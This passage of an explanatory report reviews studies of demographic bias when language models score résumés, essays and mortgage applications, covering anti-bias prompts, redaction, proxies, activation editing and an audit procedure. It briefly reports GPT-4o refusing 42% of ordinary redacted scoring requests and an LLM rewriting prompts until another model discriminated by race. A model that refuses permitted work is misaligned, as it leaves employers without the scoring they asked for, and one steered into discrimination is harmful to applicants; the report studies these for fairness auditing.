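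In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for this kind of spillover more broadly. They tested four bias-reduction methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each experiment targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions, and measured the effect on all four categories. The overall score combined stereotyping with the model's ability to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. It improved significantly in the targeted category in 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other categories.

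Those percentages combine all four methods, and only one used prompts. The other three altered the model's internal signals or parameters. The prompt method placed an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples of neutral statements, before the test text. It lowered the stereotype score in the targeted category in 18 of 40 runs (45%), which is about what chance would produce if the instruction had no effect. Chand and colleagues don't give a separate spillover figure for prompts.

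Seven of the ten models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain the weak result. The study also used StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotypical sentence and to one that contradicts the stereotype, not the model's scores or decisions. The study is therefore a reason to check other groups, but it can't show how often an instruction in a scoring prompt changes a gap between them.

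Checking other groups includes checking combinations of characteristics. In Chupilkin's hiring test, White men without degrees averaged 3.66 points less than Black women with degrees. That is almost exactly the sum of the separate gaps for education (2.13 points), race (1.14) and gender (0.37), so the combination added no extra penalty. An employer may consider a degree relevant to the job, which would make the education gap legitimate. An instruction that widened both the race gap and the gender gap by 1 point would put White men another 2 points behind Black women, but separate audits of race and gender would each show a change of only 1 point.

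## Scoring writing when language also reveals background

An essay can reveal its writer's background even without a name on it. Missing articles, unusual prepositions or slang may suggest that the writer grew up speaking another language or had little practice in formal writing. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models in the study rated texts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, as less professional in tone than texts in Standard American English. Swapping the writer's name would not detect this difference, because both versions would contain the same dialect and could get the same low score.

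These features of language may also be part of what an exam measures. Suppose a student writes, "The harvest was fail two years, so people of Paris was angry to the king." In a history exam that tests only historical understanding, the sentence deserves full credit for linking bad harvests to unrest, but its errors justify a lower score in an English-proficiency exam. Correcting the grammar before scoring could make the history exam fairer, but it would hide the skill that the English exam tests.

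Many exams fall in between. A history teacher might reserve 10 of 100 marks for clear writing. The school has to decide how much language should count before anyone can tell whether a gap between groups is unfair.

### Rewriting answers in another style

In a matched pair for writing, two answers have the same content but different language. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote model answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once with informal language and once with non-native phrasing, for a total of 180 altered answers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

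The table shows how many points the essays lost on average. All six losses are significant.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the average change was only about 0.1 points. The one significant loss was 0.40 points, when Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. But both models gave most mathematics answers nearly perfect scores, so those scores are limited evidence of how the models would treat weaker answers.

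Jadhav and colleagues found that a penalty remained despite instructions in the prompt, and they conclude that the instructions failed to prevent bias. But the study had no condition without the instructions, so the results can't show whether they had any effect.

The rewrites may also have made the essays worse. In the researchers' mathematics example, a student writes "boom x = 4", and the answer is still correct. Informal rewording can more easily weaken an argument. Changing "Uniforms may reduce bullying in some schools" to "uniforms stop bullying, simple as that" also turns a cautious claim into an absolute one, which a grader could fairly mark down.

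The research team assigned one human score per question, not one per version, so the human scores can't be used to check whether the rewritten essays were argued as well as the originals. The published average and effect size imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal essays. Such a consistent penalty could reflect a stable bias against informal language, or a loss of quality common to all the rewrites. Independent raters could distinguish these explanations by scoring the content of both versions without knowing which essays were pairs.

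Even careful checks may miss unintended changes. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used an LLM to make 104 altered answers to a Taiwanese English test, each worse on one criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters identified the intended criterion every time, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove everything else stayed the same.

### Can a model score content alone?

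Using real students' answers avoids the problem of artificial rewrites. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) used 116 answers by German ninth-graders who were asked to explain why two astronauts can't hear each other in space until their helmets touch. An expert rated each answer's physics from 0 to 2 and separately rated its vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4.

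GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini scored the physics using the expert's criteria and a prompt stating that the quality of the language "must play no role". GPT-4.1 scored 23.0% of answers lower than the expert did and 4.5% higher, while GPT-5-mini scored 15.0% of answers lower and 10.6% higher.

The researchers also trained nine conventional scoring systems on the same answers. All eleven systems were more likely to give a lower physics score than the expert did when an answer's language was weaker, after accounting for the expert's score. A one-point drop in language quality multiplied the odds of underrating by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the system. The association was statistically significant in five of the eleven.

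This result suggests that language bias can affect science subjects too. A grader can check a final number or run a program regardless of the student's writing style, but must rely on the wording to understand a physics explanation. The evidence is weaker than a matched experiment, since answers with poor language may also differ in other ways. As in the essay test, there was no condition without the instruction.

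Huang and colleagues offer a possible reason why models struggle to score one criterion at a time. In 25 small open models not trained to follow instructions, they found a pattern of internal activity for each criterion that distinguished good answers from ones made worse on that criterion. They strengthened one pattern at a time while the model scored an answer. If the models treated the criteria independently, strengthening the grammar pattern should have helped an answer with bad grammar much more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did. But the matching pattern's advantage was only about 2% of the total effect.

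The different criteria therefore had largely the same effect on these models' scores. Such a model could be given the instruction "ignore grammar" and still give a lower content score because poor grammar lowered its overall rating of the writing. Models trained to follow instructions may separate the criteria better, but the study didn't include any.

### Recognising a writer's first language

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, tested whether a model's scoring errors are related to its ability to recognise a student's background. They used 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 561 by non-native English speakers. Trained human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o scored each essay and, in a separate session, guessed the writer's gender and whether the writer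 was a native speaker.

GPT-4o predicted the language background of nearly every writer and was right 82% of the time, averaged over six essay topics. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, at 92%. The model did better than this baseline on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It predicted a gender for only 8% of essays.

GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately with human scores. When it correctly predicted a writer's language background, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers. When its prediction was wrong or uncertain, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. The study found little sign of a gender difference.

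These results don't show that recognising a non-native writer caused the larger errors. The essays that GPT-4o correctly identified probably had the most noticeable non-native features, which may also make an essay harder to score. The paper doesn't report whether the model scored these writers too high or too low.

### First languages in TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) does report a direction for the bias. The study used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. It scored them with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had extra training on 480 other scored essays. At least two trained raters had also scored each TOEFL essay, but the public data include only a low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4.0 to 5.0) band for each one.

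The model chose the same band as the raters for 77.8% of essays. Among essays that the raters put in the same band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Of the essays that the raters put in the high band, the model did the same for 85.6% of those by German speakers, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers.

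The mix of languages in the extra training does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed leaves open whether the gap is bias or a real difference in quality within each broad band. Essays that deserve 2.5 and 3.5 are both "medium", and the European-language groups had more essays near the top of the scale. If scores in each region follow a normal distribution, the published band shares give rough averages of 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian ones. The two regions would then differ by only about 0.1 points within the medium band, less than a third of the observed gap.

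Errors in the human ratings could explain more of it. Raters are more likely to have underrated an essay they put in the medium band if it comes from a higher-scoring group than if it comes from a lower-scoring one. The raters' exact scores and a second, independent rating would each help settle the question.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences. The study used eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, to score essays from a Cambridge exam for English learners. The prompts included three essays with human scores as examples. Errors were similar for Asian and non-Asian writers and for younger and older writers, with differences of up to 5% in two types of essay. However, such broad racial categories could hide differences between writers with different first languages.

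### When human raters share the bias

All these studies use human scores as a benchmark, so any bias in those scores affects the results. Suppose two groups of history answers both deserve an average of 70, but teachers give an average of 65 to the group with non-native phrasing. A model that matches the teachers exactly also scores that group 5 points too low. Comparing the model's errors between groups doesn't reveal this bias, because the errors are measured against the teachers' scores, which don't reliably measure historical understanding.

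Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, an older language model, on human-scored answers to a California science test. On the questions with the most data, the median gap between English learners and other students was 0.539 points in the human scores and 0.543 in the model's, on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers conclude that the model did not distort the difference between the groups. But the match can't show how much of the gap in the human scores came from knowledge of science and how much from the raters' reactions to language.

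Feser and Tschisgale cite earlier research in which the language of an answer influenced physics teachers' judgments of its content. A prompted model could learn the same tendency from scored examples in the prompt.

A model can also add its own language preference. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared human marks with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models' marks were more strongly related to linguistic features than the human marks were. Human markers also differ from one another. The researchers cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory psychology courses.

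### A lenient rubric that widens the gap

A rubric, the description of what each score requires, can bring the average closer to teachers' scores while widening the gap between groups. Suppose a school has equal numbers of history essays by first-language and second-language English speakers. Under the old rubric, the model gives fluent essays 68 and less fluent ones 64. The school adds "Give credit for any reasonable point that the essay makes clearly". Scores rise by 8 for fluent essays but only 2 for less fluent ones, because the model counts more points as "clear" in fluent writing.

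The averages below are for a case where 80% of first-language speakers and 30% of second-language speakers write fluently. The gap is the second-language average minus the first-language average, and we assume the teachers' scores are fair.

| | First-language | Second-language | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 73 | 71 | 72 | −2 |
| Old rubric | 67.2 | 65.2 | 66.2 | −2 |
| More lenient rubric | 74 | 69 | 71.5 | −5 |

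The new rubric moves the mean score from 5.8 points below the teachers' mean to 0.5 below. But with the old rubric, the LLM underrates both groups equally, while with the new one it overrates first-language speakers by 1 point and underrates second-language speakers by 2. Adding 5.8 points to every score under the old rubric would correct the mean without widening the gap between the groups.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) recommends correcting scores this way, using a small set of human-scored essays to estimate the model's error. The paper also reports one of the experiments closest to this example, which compared a short prompt that gave only the criteria names and the scale with one that included the full rubric. The table shows the average error of Llama 3.1 70B (the model's score minus the human score).

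| Essays | Scale | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| American school students | 1 to 6 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| English learners | 1 to 5 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| Students of English as a foreign language | 1 to 5 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

The full rubric made the model more accurate on average for the American students and harsher on both sets of learners' essays. The three sets came from different tests with different rubrics, so this difference can't be read as a widening gap between native speakers and learners. The model also gave the American essays one overall score but rated the others on several criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric may help with a single overall judgment but interfere when the model has to apply many criteria at once.

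No published study seems to have varied the wording of a rubric and reported the results by student group. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts, some with no rubric, some with a condensed rubric and some with the full rubric, but did not compare groups of students. Yang and colleagues compared groups and used five paraphrases of their prompt, but averaged the scores over all five.

The essays that Yang and colleagues used would suit the missing experiment because they include human scores and each writer's language background. A researcher could score all 5,592 essays under two rubrics and compare how much native and non-native writers' scores change. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this sample is large enough to detect a change of about 0.06 points in the gap between the two groups on the six-point scale. The researcher should compare the groups within each topic,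 because two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning.

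## Removing identity information or editing the model's internal signals

An employer can delete the name from a job application before a model scores it. If "Laura Bennett" becomes "Applicant 17" in a billing clerk application, the name can't affect the score. Schools can't do the same with the language of an essay, because removing it would change the essay. Another option is to leave the name in the text and change how the model represents it internally, which requires access to the model's internals and not just to the application.

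| Approach | What changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore gender | The prompt template | Any model, including commercial ones used over the internet |
| Redaction | The inserted case | Any model, plus software or staff to remove the details |
| Internal editing | The numbers the model computes while it reads the prompt | A model whose internals are open, or the cooperation of its developer |

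An employer that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through the developer's ordinary service can therefore try only the first two.

### An instruction and redaction on the same résumés

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested both. The researchers took 60 American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They submitted each résumé for two jobs, such as doctor and nurse, under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored every version from 1 to 10 under three conditions, for 43,200 requests in total. With the name visible and no instruction, résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher than those with male names (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203).

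The instruction told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. It changed the gap by −0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to +0.021. The researchers conclude that it produced no meaningful reduction. But the interval includes both a reduction of about two-fifths and an increase of about an eighth, so the test was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The evidence that a gap remained is much stronger, because all five models still scored women significantly higher.

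With the instruction, the standardised gap fell from 0.383 to 0.287 in GPT-4o, from 0.310 to 0.242 in Gemini and from 0.153 to 0.081 in DeepSeek. Llama's gap grew and became statistically significant but, as shown earlier, the increase could be due to chance. The researchers tested only one wording, and another might work better or worse.

The redaction test used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open tool that finds personal details in text, to replace every candidate's name with the same placeholder. In the four models in this comparison, women had scored 0.139 points higher than men, and redaction reduced that gap by 0.135 points (95% interval 0.088 to 0.183). Men's scores barely changed, which implies that the gap closed because women's scores fell to the men's level. The average score therefore fell by about 0.07 points.

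The design guaranteed part of this result. The two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so redaction made them identical and only chance could make their scores differ. Real applications from men and women also differ in other ways, so this experiment can't show how large a score gap would remain after redaction.

Chance had a large effect on scores even at temperature zero, where the models gave identical prompts the same score only 83% of the time. The score differences between identical prompts had a standard deviation of 0.572 points, compared with about 0.74 for pairs with different names. Squaring these figures suggests that random variation could account for about 60% of the variance between pairs in the main test. Repeating each request several times might have narrowed the interval for the instruction's effect by roughly a third.

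The researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of the redaction results because of its 42% refusal rate. They attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter. A plainer label such as "Applicant 17" might avoid the problem, but they tested only one placeholder. An employer needs to check for refusals before using redaction, since someone will have to review the applications the model doesn't score.

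### Proxies that survive redaction

Suppose Laura Bennett's application lists her as volunteer treasurer of a women's swimming club. A tool that removes names and pronouns would leave that line, which hints at her gender. Deleting the line would also remove evidence that she can keep accounts.

Chen and Xiao measured how much such details reveal. They gave nine open models résumés that differed only in a section on community involvement, activities and interests, and asked the models to identify which of five ethnic or cultural groups the candidate belonged to. The models were right 75.7% of the time overall. They identified every candidate's group when the clues were explicit, but between 8.6% and 69.0%, depending on the model, when the clues were subtle.

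A model may recognise a candidate's background without changing the score. In the same study, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. However, most of the models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* did find that some groups received the top score more often than others. In that study, languages revealed a candidate's ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender.

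A university's name can also act as a proxy for race. Cook and Kazinnik asked five open models to set interest rates for simulated mortgage applicants, first stating the applicant's race and then naming a university instead. The university was either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. Black applicants' rates averaged 0.18 percentage points higher when the prompt stated race, and Howard graduates' rates averaged 0.09 points higher than Brigham Young graduates'. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the university's name also signals religion, and race may not explain the whole difference.

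The mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues showed that neighbourhoods raise the same problem in lending. A lender can't simply delete the location, because it affects the property's value.

Some developers keep proxies deliberately. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts CVs for academic jobs. It removes names, contact details, addresses and birth dates but keeps the names of institutions, because these help measure how relevant a candidate is. The tool compares texts numerically and does not use a scoring prompt, but an employer that redacts applications for an LLM must also decide whether to keep such proxies.

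An employer that removes a résumé section should remove it for everyone. When Chen and Xiao had models compare the same résumé with and without an activities section, the models chose the complete version in about 59% to 65% of comparisons. Removing the section only where it reveals someone's background could therefore disadvantage those applicants.

### How affine concept editing works

Internal editing tries to neutralise a signal wherever it comes from. Each layer of a model represents every piece of text in the prompt as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the average points for men's and women's applications differ, the line between them gives a direction that corresponds to gender.

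Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which moves every activation to the same position along that direction. They calculated the directions from the invented decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written, so the résumés in their hiring test played no part in it. The method has four steps, which they carried out separately for race and gender in each layer:

1. Average the activations for each of the two groups.
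2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a wide natural range don't dominate, then scale the list to a length of 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a new prompt, move each activation v along u until its position is b.

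The formula for the last step is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. It equals the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and u. The formula changes v only along u.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the average activation is (5, 6) for women and (2, 2) for men, and that all standard deviations are 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the women's average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 and the men's is 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. The table shows the edit for one application under three names.

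| Name | Activation | Position along u | Move along u | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura Bennett | (6, 4) | 6.8 | −1.5 | (5.1, 2.8) |
| Daniel Bennett | (3, 0) | 1.8 | +3.5 | (5.1, 2.8) |
| David Bennett | (3, 1) | 2.6 | +2.7 | (4.62, 3.16) |

Laura's and Daniel's activations differ by exactly the average difference between the groups, so the edit makes them identical. David's activation differs from Laura's in a slightly different way. The edit gives them the same position along u, but their activations still differ in other directions, so the model could still score the two applications differently.

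A simpler method moves every activation to position 0 instead of the midpoint. In the example, 0 is well outside the real activations' range of 1.8 to 6.8. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that this method worked for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

### Gaps, acceptance rates and general ability after editing

Karvonen and Marks edited four open models that showed race gaps of up to 11.6 percentage points when the prompt described a real company. After the edit, gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the edit was tested only in combination with one.

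The edit also reduced gaps caused by a proxy for race. The researchers added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. In this test and another that combined a description of General Motors with a selectivity rule, race gaps reached 7.6 points without the edit and were typically below 2.5 with it. The researchers had calculated the race direction from different texts, in which names signalled race, so the reduction suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' location or prestige.

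The table shows the side effects. "Realistic" prompts include company details, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Acceptance rate, simple prompt | Acceptance rate, realistic prompt | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
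| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompt, where there was little bias to correct, and by up to 13.5 points with the realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under the realistic prompt mainly to the correction of bias.

That explanation fits Mistral better than Gemma 3 12B. If two groups are equal in size, moving one group's rate to match the other's changes the overall rate by half the gap. Mistral's race gap was 11.6 points, so lowering Black candidates' rate to White candidates' would reduce overall acceptance by 5.8 points, close to the observed 6.8. Gemma 3 12B's race gap was 10.3 points, so raising White candidates' rate would add only about 5 points. Closing a gender gap could add more, but gender gaps were generally smaller than race gaps, so the two together are unlikely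 to explain the 13.5-point increase. The edit probably also made this model more lenient with everyone.

However, greater leniency can't explain why Gemma's gap closed. Under the same assumptions as the earlier test of the selectivity rule, raising acceptance from 53.5% to 67.0% would only reduce a 10.3-point gap to about 9.4 points, so the edit must have changed how the model used race. An employer would still need to measure the change in the overall acceptance rate, since a model that accepts two-thirds of applicants produces a longer shortlist than one that accepts half.

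### When an edit doesn't transfer

An edit that works with one prompt can fail with another. Nguyen and Tan looked for race-related signals in Gemma 2B by searching for a set of dimensions where swapping one applicant's values for another's had the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. They then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average over all races. In university admissions, the bias score fell from 13.54 to 5.75 and acceptance rose by 5 points. In hiring, with dimensions found separately, the score fell from 8.55 to 5.31 and acceptance rose by 2.3 points.

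The dimensions found for admissions also worked for hiring. But when the researchers presented admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because the model rejected nearly everyone.

Deleting the race-related dimensions altogether was riskier still. In hiring, it made Gemma reject every applicant. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions did too, which suggests that the edit damaged the model's ability to do the task and didn't just remove information about race.

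The edit by Karvonen and Marks may have transferred better because their models were 6 to 13 times as large, or because they changed a single direction for race in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions in one layer. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so the reason is uncertain. An employer that edits a model should therefore repeat the audit after any change to the prompt's layout, as it would after changing an instruction.

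### Control vectors in mortgage lending

Cook and Kazinnik tried a different edit on their five models (Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Command R and Command R+, all from 2024). They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", recorded the model's activations for each sentence, and extracted the main pattern in the differences, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards treating an applicant as Black or as white.

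They tested it on 197 simulated mortgage applications, each in a Black and a white version. The table shows the results for the detailed prompt that stated race. The size of the gap is the average difference in interest rate between the two versions, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Size of gap (percentage points) | Applications with different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 0.235 → 0.128 | 64 → 53 |
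| Command R+ | 0.176 → 0.120 | 75 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065 → 0.061 | 24 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.324 → 0.095 | 31 → 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.140 → 0.039 | 52 → 19 |

Across all models and prompts, including those with a university in place of race, the control vector reduced the gap by about a third on average and by about 70% at best. Some differences remained in every test. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the vector strength that worked best on the same applications they used to report the results. Choosing the strength on one set of applications and measuring the gap on another would be a better test.

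Cook and Kazinnik applied the vector to only one group's applications, either the Black or the white versions, depending on which reduced the gap more. A lender doing the same would have to know each applicant's race and treat applications differently because of it, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on racial discrimination. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used, avoids this problem because it applies the same formula to everyone.

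The choice of group also determines who benefits. With a simple prompt that gave only race and credit score, the vector closed Mistral's gap by raising white applicants' rates to the level Black applicants were already getting. The average rate rose, and no Black applicant paid less.

Cook and Kazinnik prefer internal edits because they suspect that an instruction may only hide bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that a model can give similar outcomes while still representing race internally. Gemma 3 12B approved mortgages at similar rates for 1,500 pairs of applications with Black- and White-associated names, but the difference in activations between the paired applications grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations in certain layers could reverse nearly all of the decisions in one direction and far fewer in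 the other.

This is evidence that the signal could affect decisions under some conditions, but the pushes tested were extreme, ranging from five to 40 times the average difference between the two groups. An ordinary change of prompt may never produce anything similar. But the researchers also found that another LLM could rewrite the prompt, without openly asking for bias, until Gemma discriminated against applicants with Black-associated names.

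### Whether editing erases relevant information

The main objection to internal editing is that it may remove information the employer needs. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a certificate in bookkeeping moves an application's activation by (1, 2). Nearly all of this movement lies along the gender direction, so the edit reduces it to (−0.32, 0.24) and its length falls from 2.24 to 0.40. The certificate would then have little effect on the model, whether it belonged to Laura or Daniel. A qualification that moved the activation by (4, −3), at right angles to the gender direction, would be unaffected.

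Real models have thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such a space are usually nearly at right angles. But some qualifications are statistically related to gender or race, so their directions may overlap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives an example from Llama 2 7B. The researchers converted activations from one gender to the other, then trained new classifiers to predict the original gender and the person's profession from the edited activations. Accuracy for gender fell from 78.1% to 63.3%, but accuracy for profession also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%. A gentler version of the edit, tested while the model was writing text, removed the visible signs of the original gender and left accuracy for profession almost unchanged, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

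Karvonen and Marks respond that they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase everything the model associates with them. For example, a model could still retain the information that people stereotype nursing as a woman's job. Their data give this some support, since three of the four models lost about 1 point or less on MMLU, and acceptance rates under the simple prompt hardly changed.

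Neither measure fully answers the objection, because MMLU doesn't involve judging applicants, and a model can accept the same share of people while choosing worse ones. The missing test would compare the edited and unedited models' scores with those of trusted experts, separately for each group. Where no expert scores exist, an evaluator could use Roy and colleagues' method of removing a required qualification from each résumé, then check whether the edited model lowers the score as much as the original does.

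## Deciding whether to use a prompt

An acceptance procedure requires evaluators to decide what counts as fair before they see a prompt's results, because evaluators who decide afterward can usually find some comparison that the prompt passes.

1. Before scoring anything, list the groups, combinations of groups and outputs to check. Set a tolerance for each, meaning the largest gap the employer would accept in either direction.
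2. Compare the candidate prompts on one set of applications and choose one.
3. Test the chosen prompt on a second set, with different applications and names.
4. Check that the model still recognises better-qualified applicants.
5. Accept the prompt only if it passes every check.
6. Record the exact prompt, model version and settings, and repeat steps 3 to 5 after any change.

The tolerance should reflect how the employer will use the scores. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 10 and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups' average scores differ by 0.10 points, a cut-off that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes 46% of the lower-scoring group. A stricter cut-off that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group passes 8.4% of the lower-scoring group. An employer who finds either difference too large needs a smaller tolerance.

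A prompt passes a check only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. A prompt whose true gap equals the tolerance therefore has about a 2.5% chance of passing. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running several checks, because each extra check makes it harder for an unfair prompt to pass. However, extra checks also raise the risk of rejecting a fair prompt by chance.

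Step 3 needs only the wording the employer will use, not the several paraphrases needed to test a type of instruction in general.

### Why the fairest of many prompts looks fairer than it is

Suppose an employer tests 20 wordings, each on a separate set of 300 matched pairs, and all 20 have a true gap of 0.12 points. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.74, each measured gap has a standard error of 0.043. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true value, or about 0.04 points. The employer would think that wording was much fairer than the others, even though its lower measured gap was due to chance.

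Measuring the winner again on a second set of applications corrects this, because the chance error from the first set doesn't carry over. On average, the winner's measured gap returns to 0.12. More pairs in the first set also help. With 3,000 per prompt, the winner would seem to have a gap of about 0.095. If all the prompts share the same pairs, some of the chance error affects them equally and the exaggeration is smaller.

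Choosing among many prompts also weakens the pass mark. If all 20 prompts have a true gap exactly at the tolerance, each has a 2.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. For the same reason, an employer whose chosen prompt fails in step 3 should test the runner-up, and any prompt after it, on new applications. Reusing the second set repeatedly would turn it into another selection set.

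### An instruction that closes one gap and widens another

In this invented audit, the billing clerk prompt gives an average score of 6.8 out of 10 and favours women by 0.16 points. When the employer adds an anti-bias instruction, the average falls to 6.5. It tests both prompts on 3,000 pairs that differ in gender and 3,000 that differ in race, with a tolerance of 0.10 points.

The standard deviation within pairs is again 0.74. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error for a gap is 1.96 × 0.74 / √3,000, or 0.026 points. If the results under the two prompts are also independent, the margin for a change in the gap is √2 times as large, or 0.037 points. The table gives the 95% intervals in brackets.

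| Comparison | Old gap | New gap | Gap change | New gap within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +0.16 (+0.13 to +0.19) | +0.02 (−0.01 to +0.05) | −0.14 (−0.18 to −0.10) | Yes |
| Black minus white | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.12) | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.06) | No |

The instruction nearly eliminated the gender gap, but the race gap tripled. The whole interval for the new race gap lies outside the tolerance, so the prompt fails. It would still fail if the data were grouped by résumé. If each résumé carried twelve pairs of names and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to between −0.19 and −0.11, which is still outside the tolerance.

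A smaller audit, with 300 pairs per comparison, would have given an interval of −0.06 to just over +0.10 for the new gender gap and −0.23 to −0.07 for the race gap. The prompt would have failed both checks, but only because the audit had too little data.

The fall in the average score also matters. Women's scores fell by an average of 0.37 points and men's by 0.23, which closed the gender gap but lowered the overall average by 0.3 points, with equal numbers of women and men. If the employer keeps a cut-off of 7 and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the share of applicants who pass drops from about 42% to 31%. Lowering the cut-off by 0.3 points would restore the pass rate but would not change the race gap.

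If the race and gender gaps add up, the new prompt moves Black women from 0.11 points ahead of white men to 0.13 points behind. But the largest gap between any two groups, white women's lead over Black men, shrinks from 0.21 to 0.17 points. An employer who chose the measure after seeing the results could cite this smaller gap to call the new prompt an improvement.

The old prompt isn't acceptable either, because its gender gap is outside the tolerance. The employer needs another option, such as a different instruction, redaction or human scoring, and has to test that as well.

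### Checking that the model prefers better-qualified applicants

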